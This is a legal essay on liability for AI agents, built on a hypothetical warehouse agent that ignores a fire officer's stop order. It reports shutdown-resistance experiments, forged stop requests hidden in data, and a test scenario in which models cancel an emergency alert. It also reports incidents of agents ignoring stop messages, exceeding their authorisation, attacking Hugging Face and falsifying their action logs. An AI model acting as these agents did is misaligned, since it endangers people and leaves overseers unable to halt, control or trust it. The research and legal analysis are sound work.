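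*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading authority for treating the combined knowledge of employees as the company's knowledge. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, but it did not report these. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three parts. The appeal judges approved this instruction because companies divide their work into small pieces and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

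On this approach, the developer would count as having known that it was selling an agent that could kill people in chemical warehouses. But knowing wrongdoing is worse than carelessness because someone understood what he was doing and did it anyway, and nobody at the developer did that. The developer was negligent because it should have connected the information it had.

The bank's case is also narrower than the instruction suggests. The offence required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the appeal judges looked for wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. The prosecution also had evidence of what individual staff understood. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, another federal appeal court rejected an instruction that would have let jurors find guilty knowledge by combining individually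 innocent pieces of information, even if the people who held them had never had any contact with each other.

English judges refused to combine individuals' failings after the Southall train crash of 1997, which killed seven people. The Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identified person was guilty of it too. Parliament removed that requirement with the 2007 Act. The Australian Code allows courts to find a company negligent by adding together the conduct of several employees. This seems the better use of the idea, because negligence does not require anyone to have been aware of the danger.

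### When only the software registered the order

In versions 3 and 4, the agent recorded in the log that the fire officer's order was genuine, but nobody at either company knew of the order until after the fire. To convict a company of *knowingly* disobeying it, a prosecutor would have to show that what the agent recorded counted as the company's knowledge.

One way to do this is to treat algorithms as part of a company's mind, as Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He drew on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined a man with memory loss called Otto. Otto writes facts in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory, so Clark and Chalmers considered the notebook part of his mind. Diamantis argued that algorithms can play a similar role in a company's thinking.

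*Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposed treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. An algorithm would qualify if a company substantially controlled it and benefited substantially from it. The existing rules about employees' wrongdoing would then apply.

| Rule | Is the company guilty if only the agent registered the order? |
|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | No, because no employee knowingly disobeyed the order |
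| High managerial agent | No, because nobody senior knew of the order |
| English senior manager rule | No, because a senior manager must personally commit the offence |
| Australian culture test | Probably not, because culture can supply the guilty mind, but a human employee or representative must still do the forbidden act |
| Collective knowledge | No, because the agent is not one of the employees whose knowledge courts combine |
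| Diamantis: part of the company's mind | Possibly, if the log entry counts as information the company held |
| Diamantis: employee | Possibly, if the log entry shows that the agent "knew" |

The comparison with Otto is strained in the warehouse case, because Otto acts on what he reads in his notebook, whereas nobody read the agent's log before the fans restarted. Diamantis could reply that the agent itself used the information while running the building for the company, but that makes the agent look more like a watchman than a notebook.

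If the agent is an employee, however, the prosecutor has to show that it had a guilty mind, which reopens the dispute over whether software can know anything. A court would also have to identify the employer. The logistics company gives the agent its tasks and benefits from the work, while the developer collects a fee and can change the agent's behaviour overnight with an update. Under Diamantis's test, a court could treat both companies as employers and convict either of them even if all its human staff had been careful. Under *respondeat superior*, a court can also convict a careful company, but only if a human employee has done something wrong.

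A more modest way to stop companies escaping liability by handing tasks to software would be to base liability on receipt instead of knowledge. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted for electronic business, a company can receive a message through its computer system even if no individual is aware of it. The Act doesn't cover orders from fire officers, but legislators could write a similar rule for stop instructions. A prosecutor would then need to prove that the order reached the system, but not that the company or its agent "knew" anything.

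### Boeing and the pilots who spoke to the regulator

The Boeing 737 Max had an automatic flight-control system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but much like the warehouse agent, it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control (Fortune, 2024). The crashes killed 346 people.

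Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what its employees had hidden from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the facts that Boeing accepted. Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only during an unusual high-speed turn, but later extended it to nearly the aircraft's whole speed range. It told the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness about the change, but not the separate group that decided how much training pilots needed. That group required only a computer-based course, and Boeing avoided $243.6 million in simulator training costs.

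In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 Max noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". According to the agreement, both men then concealed the change, and the FAA group agreed to delete MCAS from the report that pilot manuals were based on.

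Until that conversation, the relevant knowledge at Boeing was divided. Some engineers knew that MCAS had changed, and the technical pilots knew what they had told the regulator. The prosecutors dated the conspiracy from November 2016, when the two pilots had both pieces of information, rather than combining what different employees had known before then. Boeing accepted responsibility under the *respondeat superior* rule because the pilots had acted within the scope of their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) adds that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. That would have given Boeing a much better defence under the Model Penal Code or the *Tesco* rule.

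In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Mark Forkner, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror suggested the matter was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", the aviation magazine *Flying* reported.

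Before Forkner was acquitted, Boeing had admitted that he deliberately deceived the FAA. The acquittal did not cancel that admission, because the charges were different and the admission was part of a negotiated settlement. But a company may have commercial reasons to settle, so its admission is weaker evidence of what an employee knew than a conviction after a trial.

Boeing itself never went to trial. The 2021 agreement required it to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to maintain an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In the 2025 agreement that replaced the deal, Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to invest at least $455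 million in compliance, quality and safety.

FlightGlobal reported that O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit refused to revive the case on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), and declined to rehear it in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing therefore has no conviction over MCAS, though prosecutors can bring the charge back if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

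### What Cruise left out

Information travelled much faster at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Nobody had told the car to stay where it was, so this was not interference with human oversight. The car moved because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic is normally a way to reach a safe state.

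Cruise staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging, though more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that internet problems had probably prevented them from seeing it clearly.

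Cruise also omitted the dragging from a written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had planned to deceive the regulators at the meetings. That attitude would be direct evidence under the Australian test, whereas under *respondeat superior* it would mainly help explain why a particular employee left something out.

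Prosecutors charged both Boeing and Cruise over what their people had told regulators, not over the deaths and injuries. This was probably the easier case to prove, because it depended on what someone knew when reporting to the regulator rather than on whether anyone had foreseen a crash. If the developer in version 4 had sent a safety regulator a test summary that left out the 12 failed drills, a prosecutor might well start with that omission.

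### Punitive damages and *Benavides v. Tesla*

A family that sues for negligence can recover compensation without proving that anyone was reckless. For punitive damages, most US states require proof of at least conscious disregard of other people's safety, or something close to it. Many also require the evidence to be "clear and convincing", a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

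States differ on whose recklessness can make a company liable for punitive damages. Some allow them for what any employee did within the scope of the job. Others follow the Restatement (Second), which requires that the employee was a manager, or that a manager authorised or approved the conduct or was reckless in employing him. California's Civil Code requires that an officer, director or managing agent personally committed the wrong, authorised or approved it, or knew of and disregarded the employee's unfitness. A managing agent is someone with substantial discretion over company policy.

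The engineer's recklessness in version 4 would therefore be enough in some states but not in California, unless someone senior knew about the drills when approving the release. This gives companies a reason to keep bad news from their executives, although an executive who deliberately stayed ignorant might count as reckless himself. In England the family would probably not receive anything comparable, because courts award exemplary damages only in a few types of case and a dead person's estate cannot claim them.

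*Benavides v. Tesla* led to the most prominent recent award of punitive damages over automated driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph, and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured (Insurance Journal, 2026). Autopilot had not resisted any attempt by McGee to take control, so the case did not involve interference with human oversight. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was never a substitute for the driver's attention, but it made bold claims when describing the features, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

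In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Florida law requires intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which it defines as conduct so reckless or careless that it shows conscious disregard for, or indifference to, people's safety. If the case against a company rests on an employee's conduct, the company must also have knowingly taken part, had officers, directors or managers who knowingly approved, or been grossly negligent itself. Tesla argued that it had not shown "reckless disregard for human life", according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

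A company can be consciously indifferent to a danger and still bear less responsibility for a crash than a driver who was looking for his phone. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, but that finding does not settle whether Tesla was consciously indifferent. An executive who sold the warehouse agent knowing about its fault would be just as reckless if an arsonist had started the fire.

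But the division of fault does affect how large the punitive award looks relative to the compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. The punitive award against Tesla is about 4.7 times its own share of the compensation, but only about 1.6 times the victims' full losses. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be roughly $128 million based on Tesla's share and $387 million based on the full losses.

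The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that has filed a brief supporting Tesla. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has made arguments to the appeal court that overlap with a state bill that died in committee in March. The bill would have allowed punitive damages against makers of advanced driving systems only in narrow circumstances.

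## What developers can be taken to foresee

The punitive damages against Tesla depended on whether the company had disregarded a danger. In the warehouse case, a court would ask the same about the developer, and to decide ordinary negligence, it would ask what the developer should have known. Both answers depend on what researchers and companies had learned before the fire about stopping AI agents.

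### Foreseeability and notice

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a real risk of that general kind of harm. Notice is the information that makes the harm foreseeable. A company has actual notice of what the relevant staff have read or seen, and constructive notice of what a reasonable company in its business would have found out.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal judged an English hospital by what was known at the time of the accident. Spinal anaesthetics given there in 1947 had left two men paralysed. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. A textbook warned of this danger in 1951. The court found no negligence because, as Lord Justice Denning put it, "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added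 that a hospital that made the same mistake after the warning would be negligent.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It expected them to follow the science and test their own products, so they can't simply wait for news of a danger to reach them.

The developer in the warehouse example would therefore have constructive notice of well-known studies on whether agents obey stop instructions, even if none of its staff had read them. That could be enough for negligence. Recklessness requires actual awareness, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the company knew of the research and realised that it applied to the product. A company's own test results make this much easier to prove, so the 12 failed drills could turn version 4 from a negligence case into a recklessness case.

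### The shutdown experiments and the dispute over unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

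OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Asking them in the user's message to allow it reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Perez cites another finding from the study, that most models were more likely to resist if the request was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for its product. A logistics company would naturally put a rule about allowing shutdown there.

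Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models had not known which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they report recreating the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it used the command immediately.

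| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown request sent only after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 or more runs each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its work. In 89 per cent of those failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was better evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing aims of their own. They did not rule out a mild preference for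 self-preservation or claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their tests, Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs.

One reader replied to the post that explicit instructions can prevent only the kinds of resistance somebody thought to mention. This is a serious objection for product designers, because a developer can't list every order a responder might give.

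The dispute over motive makes little difference to a negligence claim, because the fans may restart on either account. The explanation based on unclear instructions may even be worse for the developer, who should expect orders in an emergency to be short and incomplete. A fire officer shouting an order will not explain that it takes priority over protecting the stock, or how the agent should carry it out. Courts also weigh a risk against the burden of preventing it, so if a few sentences in the instructions can raise compliance from 7 to 100 per cent, leaving them out is hard to excuse.

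Thorstad objects that Palisade studied one task in which nobody could be hurt, and that once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance to shutdown came from a single model. His question is whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which requires far more evidence than a liability claim over one fire. He thinks even sceptics won't dispute that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But his objection about harm is also fair in the warehouse case, since a maths test is weak evidence of how often an agent would restart a fan.

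### Genuine and forged orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on much more varied work. They inserted a stop request at one of ten points in recordings of software tasks and noted how the model responded. The request came in six versions, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that a production system was down and the incident team needed the resources. With 50 tasks from each of three collections, this made 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator.

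On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on a standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, reached 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

The researchers also ran the requests without signatures. In another unsigned variation, they hid a false stop request in a file or other data that the model read while working, and the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

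| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

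This is the problem behind version 2 of the warehouse example, where the logistics company's list kept out both saboteurs and the fire officer. Without a signature, the models that were hardest to fool also tended to ignore genuine orders. Fable 5, for example, stopped for only one false request but failed to comply with 23 per cent of genuine ones. When it could check a signature, its failure rate on genuine requests fell to zero. The test with false requests didn't include a signature check, so it doesn't show whether a signature also protects the models that were easy to fool. A developer can therefore expect most models to obey genuine orders more often if it gives the fire service a way to identify itself, although an officer pressing a switch on the wall has no digital signature.

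Signing a request does not guarantee compliance either. In the sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason the models gave in those sessions was that the task came first. They also failed to comply with notices about a production incident more often than with an overseer's emergency halt (2.4 against 0.4 per cent), and models that did not comply usually questioned the notices' authenticity. Urgent language may resemble a trick, which would be a problem in a real emergency.

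Biyani and colleagues measured only how the model responded to a request inserted into an old recording. In most cases of non-compliance on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working, which does not show that it was obstructing the order. A refusal after a successful signature check is better evidence of interference.

### The emergency alert

Unlike those trials, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) included a scenario that put a fictional person in danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a model that monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it considered unimportant. An executive became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the automated call to the emergency services had to go through the model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that most models cancelled the alert when they faced conflicting goals or replacement,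 despite a warning about the consequences.

Of all these experiments, this is the closest to preventing a rescue, because the model had received the alert and could block it. But the researchers built a highly artificial situation to find out how far models would go, so it can't show how often a model would cancel a real alert. The effect of the artificiality is also hard to predict. Anthropic found that models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, so behaviour in real use could be worse. However, Gemini may have been less obedient because it suspected the shutdown notice was a puzzle.

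A court could still use the scenario as evidence of notice. A developer that now lets a model filter emergency calls could not claim that nobody had imagined a model blocking one. But the scenario would not prove that the developer knew its own model was likely to do so.

### Three incidents in 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. It started deleting emails anyway. Over the next few minutes she sent it messages including "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to the computer (Willison, 2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Yue said her real inbox was so large that the software had condensed the earlier conversation to save space,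 and her original instruction was lost.

This explains why the agent started but not why it ignored her later messages. Shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for a test version of the software, in which the developers had added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop. The software may therefore have treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation instead of commands, though the notes do not prove it. On that evidence, the incident was a failure to stop, like version 1. The test version still required the phrase to be the whole message, so a frightened user who added a reason might fail to stop the agent.

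In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident, in which agents exceeded their authorisation but did not refuse to stop. AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and it was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. Scientific American reports that the Institute also saw signs of possible deception.

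The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the same month was much larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

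For a court considering notice, the important facts are what OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand. In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required.
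- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and began adding restrictions.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. The attack on Hugging Face reached its production systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation.

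OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. That could help it where liability depends on what a senior person knew. It would be a weaker defense to a negligence claim, because a reasonable company makes sure warnings of this kind reach those leaders.

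In the incident, agents mainly acted outside their authorisation, with some interference in oversight. Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Responders ended the activity by stopping the evaluation and disabling the accounts and systems the agents had used, so the incident does not show whether the agents would have obeyed an order.

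METR acknowledges that its team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The team did not check OpenAI's account of the events in May or of how OpenAI responded, so those dates depend on the company's word and are believable mainly because they embarrass it.

OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold. A developer that sells an agent with similar protections could cite this figure in its defence, while one that removed them would have trouble explaining why.

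### What is foreseeable in late 2026

By late 2026, a developer should foresee that an agent may lose an instruction during a long task, fail to recognise an order given in unexpected words, or continue because the order conflicts with its task. The developer should also foresee that an agent that behaves well in a small test may not do so in real use. These are known failures that can occur even if the software has no mind.

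In version 1, the broken link was an ordinary engineering fault that a developer should have foreseen without any research on AI. In version 2, there are now published figures on the trade-off between obeying strangers and ignoring genuine orders, so the developer should at least have warned the logistics company about it. Foreseeability is harder to establish in version 3. The family could show that agents sometimes put a task ahead of an order they have confirmed, but the developer could reply that its own model did so in almost no published trials. Because the rates differ so much between models, the family's expert would need to test the actual agent. In version 4, evidence about the actual agent already exists.

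None of this research shows how often an agent controlling real machinery would defy a responder while someone was in danger. The experiments used text, software tasks and invented emergencies, and none of the three incidents was a physical emergency. The robotaxis that blocked ambulances and fire engines are better evidence about physical emergencies, but most of those cases were failures to stop or to move.

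The developer would argue that tests on programming tasks reveal a risk of lost files, not of death. The family could answer with *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy was badly burned after a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The harm an agent can do by ignoring an order depends on what it controls. A developer that connects one to the fans in a chemical warehouse should be able to work out that ignoring an order could injure someone, even if every published test involved code.

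A developer may not be able to rely for long on what was foreseeable at the date of sale. Under *Roe*, courts judge a defendant by what was foreseeable when it acted, but software companies continue to act after a sale by sending updates, and they can warn every customer quickly. Many US states require sellers to give reasonable warnings about dangers discovered after a sale, and English negligence law can require the same. A developer that sold its agent in early 2025 should therefore have reconsidered the agent's risks as the evidence accumulated.

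### The incentive not to test

Penalizing companies more heavily for risks they knew about can discourage them from testing. Publishing the results can add to their legal risk: California's attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosures in his complaint against the company. But in the United States, claimants can usually obtain internal test results through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so keeping results private protects a company less than never testing. Published research also puts competitors on notice of the risks it describes.

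Some invented figures show how a heavier penalty for knowledge could affect the decision to test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent has a serious fault, which would lead to £20 million in compensation. A test that is certain to find the fault costs £0.5 million, and a £1 million repair prevents three quarters of the failures. If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = £4 million. If it tests and repairs, the cost is

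0.5 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.25 × 20) = £1.7 million.

Now suppose that, because the developer knew about the fault, juries add punitive damages of three times the compensation for the failures that remain. The cost of testing and repairing becomes

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.25 × 80) = £4.7 million.

A developer that looks for faults and repairs the ones it finds can pay more in damages than one that never looked, but only if juries treat it as reckless despite the repair. They should not do so if the repair was a reasonable response and the remaining risk was justified. The law should therefore base punitive damages on what a developer did after finding a fault, not on whether it found one. A developer that read the results of the 12 failed drills and changed nothing would still face punitive damages.

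Courts can also discourage developers from staying ignorant of an agent's risks. Under *Borel*, manufacturers already have a duty to test their products, so a judge could find a developer negligent for selling an agent for dangerous sites without running any emergency drills. Legislators could go further and have courts presume that an untested agent would have failed the drill unless the developer proves otherwise. That would help the family, who would otherwise have to prove what a test would have shown when the company chose not to run it.

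Keeping test results out of court altogether would be a worse solution. Some American judges have recognised a privilege for a company's critical reviews of itself, but in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992) a federal appeal court refused to apply it to routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. In the warehouse case, such a privilege would deprive the family of their best evidence. US aviation offers more limited protection. Pilots can report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly reduce penalties for developers that promptly report and repair a fault, without affecting injured people's right to compensation.

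Outside investigators face a related pressure. METR admits in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. It has since called for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents, which would examine the training behind the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. If the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, the investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

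## Liability without proof of fault

The worker's family may be able to win compensation without evidence of what the developer foresaw. Under strict liability, they have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the death. The developer then has only a few defences.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", in May because it left products placed on the market that day under neither law. Governments must turn the Directive into national law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany has taken significant steps, while Spain is at an early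 stage. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that this includes software in the cloud and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The family could therefore claim against the company that made the warehouse agent. If the general-purpose model inside the agent was defective and made the agent defective, they could also claim against the company that trained the model. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes them.

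Using the agent does not make the logistics company a manufacturer, but building it for its own use or substantially modifying it would. The company also cannot claim for its burnt stock, because the Directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for work.

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public may expect, taking into account how people will foreseeably use the product, any ability it has to learn, and any equipment connected to it. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts toward finding it defective. The same reasoning should apply to an emergency stop control.

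Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can't do so if the defect is in software under their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that its agent learned only after installation to restart the fans. If learning or an update changes the agent substantially, it counts as newly supplied on the date of the change, so an agent sold in 2025 and heavily retrained in 2027 would arguably come under the new rules.

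A developer is not liable if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant. Few developers that still update their agents could establish this defence now that experiments on stop instructions have been published.

Most of the evidence the family needs is on the developer's computers. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose what is relevant, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The developer may even have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If it fails to comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The family can also rely on other presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut:

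- The agent is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that requires it to keep a log.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use has the same effect.
- If the agent is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

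The first presumption will be less useful until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, and the EU has postponed them. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

### The four versions under the Directive

Suppose the warehouse is in an EU country that implemented the Directive on time, and the developer sold the agent after the deadline.

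- In version 1, the recitals are directly helpful. A product that relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when it loses the connection may be defective. The same should be true of an agent that restarts a fan because a broken link has hidden the reason it stopped. If a contractor had cut the cable, the developer would still owe the full amount.
- Version 2 is the hardest for the family, because the agent did what its customer told it to do. They would argue that the public expects a fire officer to be able to stop a fan, and that a developer should foresee customers forgetting to put the fire service on the list. The developer would reply that the public also expects a chemical warehouse to resist saboteurs. The manager who wrote the list may have been careless, but the family would have to claim against the logistics company under other national law.
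- In version 3, nobody has to decide whether the agent "knew" who had given the order. The log shows that it registered a stop instruction and restarted the fans anyway. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that the behaviour causes.
- In version 4, the family receives the same compensation as in version 3. The results of the failed drills would make the defect easier to prove, and they would defeat any argument that nobody could have discovered it.

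### What the Directive leaves out

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who do have to prove fault. It would have required disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive might have helped the family in version 2, because their best claim is against the deployer.

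The Product Liability Directive is also poorly suited to accidents during testing. A manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer would try to use that defence if an unreleased agent escaped from a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes liability for harm before commercial release as part of the renewed debate. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist members of the European Parliament asked for the withdrawn proposal to be revived, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that covers testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies, and fines paid to regulators do not compensate the families of people who are killed.

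Italy has legislated ahead of the EU. Its decree, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq.

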